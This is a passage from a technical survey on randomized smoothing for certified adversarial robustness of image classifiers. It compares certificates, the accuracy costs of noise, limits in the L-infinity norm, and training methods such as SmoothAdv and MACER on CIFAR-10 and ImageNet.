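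Lin and colleagues don't establish a formal guarantee for the actual vote, although they say their method preserves such guarantees. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not the error from using it in place of the network. They bound the second error in theory, but that bound contains an unspecified constant, requires the spread of the scores to be small, and isn't subtracted from the certificate. The linear approximation also needs small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 28.

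The reported numbers suggest the same problem. A radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires p_A to be at least 84.1%. Direct sampling confirmed a p_A that high for only 0.8% of pictures with a network trained without noise, while the approximation reported one for 81.1% with another network. If the two networks are comparable, as the training descriptions suggest, the approximation must greatly overstate p_A for most pictures. The 81.1% is therefore not a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy, and it shouldn't count as a reduction in E − C.

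Another way to raise the vote share is to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why the usual formula can then give false certificates. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the remaining copies are labelled A. Only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled A. The smoothing theorem applies to that 9% rather than to the 90%, because the share of copies that the filter keeps can also change when the picture moves.

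In Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, labelled A, and above 1, labelled B. At input −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at input 0, which is 0.1 away. They also found verified label changes inside the radii this formula gives for a previously released confidence filter.

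They fix this by counting votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones. This gives exactly 0.1 in the counterexample and preserves the guarantee for each picture, provided the filter follows a fixed rule. The usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex region. For other filters, a proven limit on how widely the retained noise spreads can justify a larger certificate. In one constructed case with a true radius of 0.1, counting all copies certified 0.041 and the limit on spread certified 0.095. They also used such a limit to certify more pictures for a trained image classifier with a suitable filter. These results do not change the standard certificate for an unfiltered classifier.

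In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) weaken the guarantee to save computation. They replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a separate calibration set of unlabelled pictures so that, on average over future inputs, the test approves a changed prediction at most 5% of the time. This requires the calibration pictures and the clean versions of future inputs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The guarantee holds only on average, so any particular approved picture may be vulnerable.

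On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, standard smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70.1% of inputs. The fast test accepted 56.1% using one run of the network, not counting the runs used to choose the label. Running the full certification on the inputs it rejected raised the total to 72.4%. The 2.3-point gain over standard smoothing is smaller than the 5% of false acceptances that the method allows. The paper's contribution is therefore speed, and the extra acceptances aren't evidence that the standard certificate was missing robust images.

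### How much of the difference the repairs recover

The repairs that keep the per-picture guarantee have probably recovered only a few points of E − C at the L2 budget of 0.5. Taking more samples recovers less than half a point, and counting rivals separately helps mostly at high noise. Using gradient information has helped only marginally, though in theory it could recover up to about 11 points. Double sampling is the most promising repair because it can in principle find the exact radius, but it depends on choosing a second distribution that reveals where the errors lie.

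The remaining difference could still be large, even though these methods haven't recovered more of it. They all still allow for classifiers far worse than a typical network, and the ten-coordinate example shows how much this can reduce the certified radius. But the unrecovered part of E − C may also include pictures that are fragile in ways current attacks haven't found.

Clean accuracy sets a firmer limit on how much a better certificate could achieve, because a smoothed classifier can't be more accurate under attack than it is on clean pictures. In Lin and colleagues' run of standard smoothing with noise training and σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.4% at radius zero and 41.4% at radius 0.5. A perfect certificate for the top class against all the others could therefore add at most 22 points. The leading adversarially trained network scores 85% under attack, so a gap of nearly 22 points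 would remain even with a perfect certificate.

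## Third explanation: the noise costs accuracy

Even a perfect certificate would not remove the errors a smoothed classifier makes on unperturbed images. Many of these errors occur because the noise hides detail that the base classifier needs.

### How large the noise is

Gaussian noise on d pixel values has a typical L2 length of σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.25 the noise has a length of about 13.9, which is about 28 times the perturbation of 0.5 that it guards against. On ImageNet, the same noise level gives a length of about 97, or 194 times the perturbation. The noise typically changes each pixel value by about 64 on the 0-255 scale, whereas a perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two.

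The certificate depends only on the noise along the direction of the attack, where its standard deviation is just 0.25. But the defender doesn't know that direction in advance, so the noise has to cover all 3,072 directions equally, and the base classifier has to classify images with all of that noise added. Adversarial training at this budget, by contrast, never perturbs an image by more than 0.5 in L2 norm.

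Comparing lengths exaggerates the difficulty, because random noise partly cancels out across neighbouring pixels. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a hummingbird with noise at σ = 0.5, which is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels and hard at 56 by 56.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The table gives the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. The no-noise column comes from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), which measured the accuracy of undefended networks class by class. The column gives accuracy for the median class, and overall accuracy is probably a little lower because a few classes do much worse than the rest.

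| | No noise (median class) | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 78% | – | 67% | 57% | 44% |

On ImageNet, smoothing lowers accuracy by roughly 10 points at σ = 0.25, 20 at 0.5 and 30 at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by about 13, 24 and 43 points. By comparison, the L2 models in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench lost 3.5 points on average against undefended networks of similar architecture, although many of the L2 models had extra training data.

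How much of the visible gap a better certificate could close therefore depends on the noise level. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers with σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 have almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but clean accuracies of 66% and 77%. Even with a perfect certificate, the first would stay at least 19 points behind the leading adversarially trained network, and the second at least eight. (CERTIFY's abstentions count as errors here, so the true minimums may be slightly lower.)

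Noise also lowers the vote share on pictures that the classifier still gets right, so certified accuracy starts to fall before clean accuracy does.

### Why one noise level can't suit every picture

Low noise limits the certified radius, however well the classifier recognises the images. High noise raises this limit, but the classifier then no longer gives the correct label to most noisy copies of an image near a class boundary.

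Mohapatra and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.0, the average certified radius among correctly classified pictures rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but fewer pictures were classified correctly. When they counted misclassified pictures as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at about 0.5, for σ between 0.5 and 1.0, and then fell to 0.32.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the noise level giving the largest certified radius varied substantially across CIFAR-10 test images. Using one noise level for every image therefore gives some of them a smaller certified radius than another level would.

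### Shrinking decision regions

A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that smoothing shrinks many such regions, the simplest being a ball.

Suppose the base classifier returns class A inside a ball of radius r and class B everywhere else. For an input at distance s from the centre, about half of the noisy copies land within √(s² + σ²d) of the centre. Class A therefore wins the vote only if s² + σ²d is less than r², so the smoothed region is a ball of radius

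√(r² − σ²d)

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, σ²d is 192. A ball of radius 20 shrinks to 14.4, one of radius 15 shrinks to 5.7, and any ball with a radius below 13.9 disappears. The base classifier would withstand every attack up to length 13 at the centre of a ball of radius 13, but the smoothed classifier would misclassify the centre itself.

With c classes, A might win with as little as 1/c of the vote, so its region can survive more noise. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the region still disappears once σ exceeds r√(c/d). CERTIFY requires more than half of the vote, so it stops issuing certificates at a lower σ.

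Smoothing can shrink a region even if it isn't enclosed on all sides. The tip of a cone retreats in proportion to σ, because most directions from a point near the tip lead out of the cone. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the proof covers cones whose sides make an angle of less than 83.2° with the axis. Smoothing moves these curved and pointed boundaries inwards but leaves a single flat boundary in place.

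The theory also gives a limit on σ that doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If a class's region lies entirely within the smallest ball containing all possible pictures, smoothing can't certify any point in it when σ is above about 0.71. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1.0 nevertheless certified 34% of pictures at radius 0.5. Its base classifier must have learned regions that extend well beyond the permitted pixel values, which is possible because it trained on noisy pictures.

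Classes whose regions shrink most lose the most accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network was 78% accurate on its weakest class and 96% on its strongest. Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers trained with noise averaged 55% and 89% on their weakest and strongest classes at σ = 0.25, and 21% and 73% at σ = 1.0. Cats were affected most. In one comparison at σ = 1.0, the classifier recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. The average clean accuracy at a given noise level therefore does not show the large differences between classes.

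### What training on noise can and can't repair

Smoothing lowers accuracy far more when the network hasn't been trained on noise. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one, so the network assigned most noisy pictures to the same class.

Training on noisy copies expands each class into the surrounding space. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that compact classes expand most because more of their pictures lie near the edge. This partly offsets the shrinkage, but at high noise some compact classes can expand so far that the classifier assigns them pictures from other classes. The training objective also differs from the final task, since it penalises errors on each noisy copy separately, while the smoothed classifier only needs the right class to win the vote.

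Standard noise training uses one noisy copy of each picture at a time. Mohapatra and colleagues averaged the loss over more copies to test whether a poor estimate of the loss was reducing accuracy. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 46% with one copy to 52% with 25, but fell to 0% with 50. The small gain suggests that a better estimate won't solve the problem. The drop at 50 copies is harder to interpret and may reflect a training failure rather than a general effect of using more copies.

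*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) shows that noise training itself reduces the set of functions a network can fit to its training data. However, it also brings the network's test accuracy closer to its training accuracy.

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied when noise training helps, assuming two classes and a learner that finds the best possible classifier for its training distribution. This depends on their "interference distance", roughly the distance between separate regions of the same class. If the regions are far apart, noise training shrinks them and smoothing shrinks them again, so training without noise gives better clean accuracy. If they are close together, noise training can join them into a larger region that remains after smoothing.

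A one-dimensional example similar to theirs shows how this works. Class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, and class 0 the rest of the line. The noise is uniform, so the vote at a point depends on how much of a window around it belongs to each class.

1. Smooth with a window 4.2 wide. Even a window containing both stretches of class 1 gives it only 2.0/4.2 of the vote, or 48%. Class 1 disappears.
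2. Train first with noise from a window 0.5 wide. At every point in the gap, class 1 fills 60% of this smaller window, so the learner assigns the gap to class 1.
3. Smooth again with the window of 4.2. Class 1 now fills up to 2.2/4.2 of the window, or 52%, and wins everywhere between 0 and 2.2. Only inputs in the gap are wrong.

If the gap were wider than 0.25, the training noise would no longer fill it, and class 1 would disappear as before. Training with the full 4.2 window would also fail, because the learner would assign everything to class 0. The best training noise can therefore differ from the smoothing noise.

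In Pal and Sulam's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with some noise always improved clean accuracy, which suggests that real image classes have small interference distances. The training noise that gave the best clean accuracy often differed from the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues, who measured certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, got the best results when the two noise levels matched, and found that too little training noise hurt more than too much. These results are compatible because the training noise that gives the best clean accuracy need not give the largest vote shares. Pal and Sulam's theory covers only clean accuracy.

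### Choosing the noise for each picture

If different pictures need different amounts of noise, σ could depend on the input, but the ordinary certificate would then fail because its proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ. Suppose a rule assigns σ = 0.25 to a picture and the top class receives 97.7% of the vote, so the formula gives a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.1 is within that radius, but it might change the assigned σ to 1.0, and another class might win at that noise level.

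Even small changes in σ are a problem in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the typical length of the noise is 13.9 at σ = 0.25 and 14.4 at σ = 0.26, while the length varies by only about 0.2 from sample to sample. The two sets of noisy samples barely overlap even when they have the same centre, so the vote in one is weak evidence of the vote in the other. This helps explain a 2022 result by Súkeník and colleagues, described by Sun and colleagues, that proofs based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only slightly. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) point out that, for this reason, some other methods of choosing σ for each input gave invalid certificates.

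Lyu and colleagues keep the guarantee by returning to differential privacy. Their classifier looks at the picture several times, with fresh Gaussian noise each time, and can use earlier noisy views to decide what to do next. Since these decisions depend on the picture only through noisy views, the analysis already accounts for any influence the attacker has on them. For noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the usual radius formula holds with an overall σ given by

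1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²

For an overall σ of 0.5, the first view could have noise of 1.0 and the second 0.577. Averaging them with the right weights gives noise of 0.5, so adapting the second step to the first doesn't reduce the certified radius.

Lyu and colleagues used the first view to produce a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the picture, so the second view can have less noise. Accuracy rose by up to 15 points on a benchmark they built from CIFAR-10 and by up to 7.7 points on face attributes, and certified accuracy rose by up to 1.6 points on ImageNet. But these gains are for L-infinity attacks, where Gaussian smoothing does worse as the number of pixels grows. An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the unmasked pixels, so the mask doesn't justify reducing the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same composition rule to L2 attacks. It starts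 from pure noise and reconstructs the picture over many steps, using a noisy view of the input to guide each one.

Sun and colleagues' method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, varies σ itself and certifies the choice:

1. A first smoothed classifier, with a fixed noise level, chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY finds a radius within which this choice can't change.
2. A second classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, labels the picture. CERTIFY finds a radius for the label.
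3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Every perturbed picture within the final radius gets the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies there, and the choice of σ further away doesn't matter. Each certification uses half the permitted failure probability. Certifying a picture took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

The table shows their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin, uses the largest σ that can certify each image. All five classifiers remove noise with a diffusion model before classifying.

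| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues report that Dual improves on Multiscale by 15.6% in relative terms at radius 0.5, or about six percentage points. But the classifier with a fixed σ of 0.25 does almost 12 points better than Dual at that radius, even though Dual was trained further and the fixed classifiers weren't. On ImageNet, Dual certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, against 55.8% for Multiscale and 64.4% for a fixed σ of 0.5. Dual's strength is that one classifier performs reasonably well over a wide range of radii. This doesn't help on a benchmark with a single budget, because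 the defender can choose the best σ for that budget.

The first classifier in Dual also has an accuracy problem. Sun and colleagues set its noise at least as high as the largest σ on the list, so that the classifier wouldn't limit the final radius. It therefore has to choose a noise level for every picture from very noisy copies, even for pictures that would do best with little noise.

Better base classifiers have reduced the accuracy loss at the L2 budget of 0.5, but input-dependent noise has not. With σ = 0.25, the fixed classifier in the table has a clean accuracy of 86.6%, almost ten points higher than Cohen and colleagues' classifier at the same noise level. Part of the 2019 loss therefore came from the base classifier, not from an unavoidable loss of detail. At σ = 1.0, the newer classifier gains only about one point, although further training might improve it. The 86.6% is also slightly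 above the 85% that the leading adversarially trained network scores under attack, so clean accuracy alone no longer guarantees that adversarial training is ahead at σ = 0.25.

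## Why the gap is wider on L-infinity benchmarks

The comparison so far has used the L2 norm, which suits smoothing because smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness within an L2 ball. Most robustness research uses the L-infinity norm. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls it the most standard threat model. Bunzel's survey of RobustBench covered about five times as many CIFAR-10 models for the L-infinity budget of 8/255 as for the L2 budget of 0.5.

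Moving from that L2 budget to 8/255 in L-infinity lowers the best adversarially trained score on RobustBench from 85% to 74%, and the best certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues from 43% to about 10%. Certified accuracy falls three times as far as accuracy under attack, so the visible gap, A − C, widens from 42 to 64 points.

### Fitting the box inside a ball

An L-infinity budget of e lets the attacker change each of the d pixel values by at most e. The L2 norm of the perturbation is largest when every value changes by the full amount:

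√(e² + e² + … + e²) = e√d

The perturbations permitted under an L-infinity limit of e form a box that fits inside an L2 ball of radius e√d, where d is the input dimension, and touches it only at the corners. Dividing a certified L2 radius by √d therefore gives a certified L-infinity radius.

When only the vote is known, this conversion gives the best L-infinity certificate possible with Gaussian noise, though Salman and colleagues call it naive. A perturbation at a corner of the box has L2 length e√d. If that exceeds the certified L2 radius, some base classifier with the same vote produces a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes there.

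For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 becomes an L2 radius of 1.74. The certificate has to cover the whole L2 ball of that radius, which contains much more than the L-infinity box. For example, the ball includes perturbations that move three pixel values all the way from 0 to 1, while the L-infinity attacker can't move any value by more than 8/255.

Certifying such a large radius requires a lot of noise. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples certifies a radius of only 0.95. To reach 1.74, the base classifier must return the top class on about 99.97% of noisy copies with σ = 0.5, or about 96% with σ = 1.0. In 2019, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 was 10% for Cohen and colleagues and 24% for Salman and colleagues, who reached 25% with extra training data. Newer smoothed classifiers don't necessarily do better at this radius. The best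 of the five that Sun and colleagues compared in 2025 certified 19.5% at 1.25, so none could certify more than that at 1.74.

The conversion requires a much larger L2 radius on ImageNet, where √d is about 388 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 becomes a radius of 6.09. The published ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues stop at a radius of 3.0. Those of Salman and colleagues stop at 3.5, where certified accuracy was 17%. Neither group used noise above σ = 1.0 on ImageNet. Certifying a radius of 6.09 with σ = 1.0 would take about 12 billion noisy copies of each picture, all labelled the same. With the usual 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 29% at a radius of 1.5 corresponds to an L-infinity budget of slightly less than 1/255.

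Smoothing does well at small L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 converts to an L2 radius of only 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. This was the best certified result at 2/255 at the time. In their comparison, the best single network with a direct L-infinity proof certified 53.9%, and an ensemble certified 63.6%.

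Salman and colleagues chose the 68.2% model from all the models they had trained, some of which used extra data. In a comparison without extra data, Blum and colleagues list 60.8% for Salman and colleagues' method and 62.6% for their own, which combines smoothing with TRADES. No other method in that comparison exceeded 54.0%.

The order reverses at 8/255, where the verifiable five-layer network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, compared with 24% or 25% for Salman and colleagues. Direct proofs don't require the network to resist perturbations in the part of the L2 ball outside the L-infinity ball, and this advantage matters more as the budget grows.

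### Other kinds of noise

Three papers from 2020 show that no noise distribution can avoid losing a factor of about √d for L-infinity if the certificate uses only the class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that distributions other than the Gaussian might give equally natural guarantees for norms other than L2, and Laplace noise had already done so for L1.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise on each pixel value is independent and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof constructs a base classifier that defeats any such noise. With two classes, it goes as follows:

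1. Let S be the sum of all d noise values. Positive and negative values partly cancel, so S has a standard deviation of only σ√d.
2. Let the base classifier return A when S is below a cut-off s and B otherwise. Choose s so that A receives a share p_A of the vote.
3. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a variable can fall far from its mean. Since S is symmetric, it gives 1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/(2s²), so s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)).
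4. Now let the attacker add e to every pixel value. This raises the total by e·d, and B wins as soon as e·d exceeds s. No L-infinity radius above s/d can therefore be valid for every base classifier, and s/d is at most σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)).

When summed across an image's pixel values, the attacker's changes all add up, while the noise partly cancels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 14, but adding 8/255 to every pixel value raises the total by 96.

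Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which shrinks with d at the same rate as this limit. For the same σ and p_A, other independent noise could certify a radius at most 1.7 times as large when p_A is 90%, and 3.0 times as large when it is 99%.

Chebyshev's inequality becomes loose as p_A nears one, so Kumar and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. Together, the two limits imply that every distribution in this family certifies less than four times the Gaussian radius when p_A is at least 70%.

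A different distribution might still help if its noise disrupted the network's predictions less, since p_A would then be higher. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, retraining the classifier for each distribution. The shape of the noise had almost no effect on p_A, which depended on σ.

Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise at certifying L-infinity robustness, even though it fills a box around the picture, the same shape as an L-infinity ball. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker shifts each one by 0.1% of the box's width, the old and new boxes share 99.9% of their extent along each axis but only 0.999³⁰⁷², or about 5%, of their volume. With σ = 0.25, uniform noise can't certify an L-infinity radius of 0.08/255 even with a unanimous vote, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.7/255 with a vote of 99%.

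### How the limit depends on the norm

L2 and L-infinity are both Lp norms. The Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). Raising p gives more weight to the largest changes, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. For p of at least 2, an Lp certificate from Gaussian noise equals the L2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p), and Kumar and colleagues' limits for independent noise contain the same factor.

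| Norm | Divisor on CIFAR-10 | Divisor on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L3 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| L4 | 7.4 | 19.7 |
| L-infinity | 55 | 388 |

At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so these results don't determine how large an L2 radius smoothing can certify on large images. They show only that the number of pixels doesn't by itself reduce that radius.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution. They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a set margin. The noise distribution must then overlap substantially with a copy of itself shifted by any permitted perturbation. An L-infinity box has many long diagonals at right angles to one another, so the noise must spread widely along all of them. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the variance of the noise on 99% of the pixel values must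 grow in proportion to d.

They conclude that the noise will drown out the picture as pictures get larger, and that Gaussian smoothing, with the L2 radius divided by √d, is almost optimal in how fast the noise must grow. The constants in their theorem are very loose, however. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a vote of 75% to 25%, the theorem requires an average noise level of only about 0.09, while Gaussian smoothing needs 2.6. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a much better noise distribution at this picture size.

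*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. It uses the theory of Banach space cotypes, which describes the geometry of normed spaces, to limit certified accuracy directly. For large input dimension d and p above 2, no smoothing method that uses only label probabilities can achieve nontrivial certified accuracy beyond an Lp radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for L-infinity.

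Yang and colleagues' theorem holds even if the noise distribution varies arbitrarily with the input. Varying the noise this way, which Kumar and colleagues had suggested as a way forward, therefore can't remove the dependence on dimension unless the certificate also uses other information.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing. Lyu and colleagues apply a similar idea by using masks to hide irrelevant parts of an image. Hiding three quarters of the pixels halves the L2 length of the longest L-infinity perturbation that can reach the classifier.

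### Do larger pictures tolerate more noise?

The factor of √d would matter less if classifiers could tolerate more noise in larger images. Cohen and colleagues use an averaging argument to suggest that doubling an image's width and height lets both σ and the certified L2 radius double. Since √d also doubles, the L-infinity radius would stay the same.

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, which added no detail, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy curves for L-infinity were similar at all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues instead shrank the images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, so the larger versions had more detail, and kept σ at 0.12. The base classifier recognised the larger versions so much better that certified radii grew with image size, even for Lp norms with p above 2.

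Kumar and colleagues call this scenario artificial because people generally use larger images for tasks that need the extra detail. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median certified L2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the L-infinity radius shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. Cohen and colleagues certified an L2 radius of 0.5 for a little under half of the images in each dataset. That corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

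Clean accuracy also shows that larger pictures tolerate more noise, but not in proportion to their size when the task is also harder. By the averaging argument, σ = 1.0 on ImageNet should do about as much harm as σ = 0.14 on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet pictures are seven times as wide and tall. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, σ = 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by roughly 30 points on ImageNet, while σ = 0.12 lowered it by about 8 on CIFAR-10.

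### Robustness beyond the limits

All these theorems limit what can be proved from class probabilities, not the true L-infinity robustness of a particular smoothed classifier, which depends on the underlying network. The worst case in Kumar and colleagues' proof is a classifier that uses only the sum of all the pixel values, which is an implausible way to classify images.

At the other extreme, suppose the base classifier looks at a single pixel and returns A when its value is below a threshold. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 97.7%, the threshold lies 0.5 above the pixel's current value. Smoothing does not move this boundary, so an L-infinity attacker has to change that pixel by 0.5, or about 127 steps out of 255. The certificate computed from the vote covers only 2.3 steps, because the classifier that adds up every pixel could have produced the same vote. Certificates that also use the gradient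 of the vote, or samples from a second noise distribution, could in principle distinguish the two classifiers.

Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, so a certified accuracy near zero at 8/255 is weak evidence that a smoothed classifier is fragile there. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at that budget but labels 77% of clean images correctly. Judging by its certificates alone, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 77%. Their classifiers with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 can certify some images at 8/255, but their clean accuracies are only 66% and 47%, so even with perfect certificates they would be at least 8 and 27 points behind the leading adversarially trained network's score under attack.

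## Fourth explanation: the base classifier was trained for a different target

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on pictures with random noise added, and such noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose. They did not train the classifiers to keep the vote high at the nearby pictures an attacker could reach. According to the fourth explanation, this is the main weakness of smoothing, and better training can remove it.

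Researchers can test this explanation by changing the base classifier and keeping the theorem and CERTIFY the same. Such changes have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 43% to more than 65%.

### Training on attacks against the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues combined noise training with adversarial training, using their SmoothAdv attack on the smoothed classifier. Training on one picture goes like this:

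1. Draw m noise patterns with standard deviation σ, where m is between 1 and 8.
2. Starting from the unperturbed picture, take between two and ten attack steps without going further than an L2 distance ε. At each step, estimate the gradient by averaging over the same m noise patterns.
3. Add those m noise patterns to the perturbed picture.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on the m resulting pictures.

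Salman and colleagues reuse the noise patterns because they expect this to stabilise the attack. They also raise ε gradually over the first ten passes through the training data.

They kept both the certificate and the network architectures of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. It reached 63% when they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary network, and 62% when they first trained the network on shrunken ImageNet images. On ImageNet itself, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56%.

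This gain came almost entirely from increasing the vote on pictures that the classifier already got right, rather than from labelling more clean pictures correctly. The best ImageNet classifier at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 65%, compared with 67% for the earlier one. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.25. SmoothAdv training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 57%, while clean accuracy went from 75% to 74%. The share of correctly labelled pictures with a certificate at that radius therefore rose from 57% to 77%.

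A larger ε tends to lower accuracy at small radii and raise it at large ones. In one series of CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.25 to 2.0 lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 53% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 51% to 46%, but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 39% to 42%. More noise patterns per picture tended to help. With one pattern and up to six attack steps, no classifier exceeded 54% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

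SmoothAdv training is slow. Zhai and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data at 1,990 seconds, about 63 times as long as a pass of noise training.

### Why ordinary adversarial training is not enough

A simpler approach is to train a network with ordinary PGD and then smooth it. Salman and colleagues tried this both with the perturbed images alone and with Gaussian noise added after the attack. They compared both versions with SmoothAdv, using two attack steps, one noise pattern and the same ranges of ε and σ throughout. The SmoothAdv classifiers had noticeably higher certified accuracy at all radii.

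The first method fails for much the same reason as smoothing an ordinary network. Its training perturbations were at most 2.0 long, far shorter than the smoothing noise. A network that resists small, carefully chosen changes won't necessarily resist large random ones.

The second method includes noise, but it computes the attack on the noise-free image, while a smoothed classifier runs its base classifier only on noisy images. A perturbation that fools the network on the noise-free image may hardly affect the vote. With a single noise pattern, SmoothAdv differs from this method only in adding the noise before the attack instead of after it. The results therefore suggest that much of the benefit comes from attacking the network on the kind of input it will have to classify.

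### Training without an attack

Zhai and colleagues removed the attack and put the certified radius into the loss. A picture can fail to be certified at a given radius because the smoothed classifier mislabels it, or because the label is right but the radius is too small. Their method, MACER, has a term in the loss for each kind of failure:

1. Run the network on several noisy copies of the picture (16 on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and average the class probabilities.
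2. Take minus the logarithm of the average probability of the correct class. This term penalises wrong labels.
3. If the correct class has the highest average, compute a certified radius from the usual formula, with average probabilities in place of vote shares.
4. Add a penalty proportional to the shortfall between this radius and a target of 4σ.

Like SmoothAdv, MACER uses probabilities because vote counts have no useful gradient. The target keeps training stable. Without it, the loss would keep falling as the radius grew, which would push probabilities toward one, where the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit.

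Zhai and colleagues reported that, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MACER had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 81%, compared with 57% and 74% for SmoothAdv. At radius 0.75, SmoothAdv had the higher certified accuracy, 47% to 43%. On ImageNet, MACER's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 57%, one point higher than SmoothAdv's. MACER took about a quarter as long as SmoothAdv for each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data but needed more passes, so total training time fell only from 83 hours to 62.

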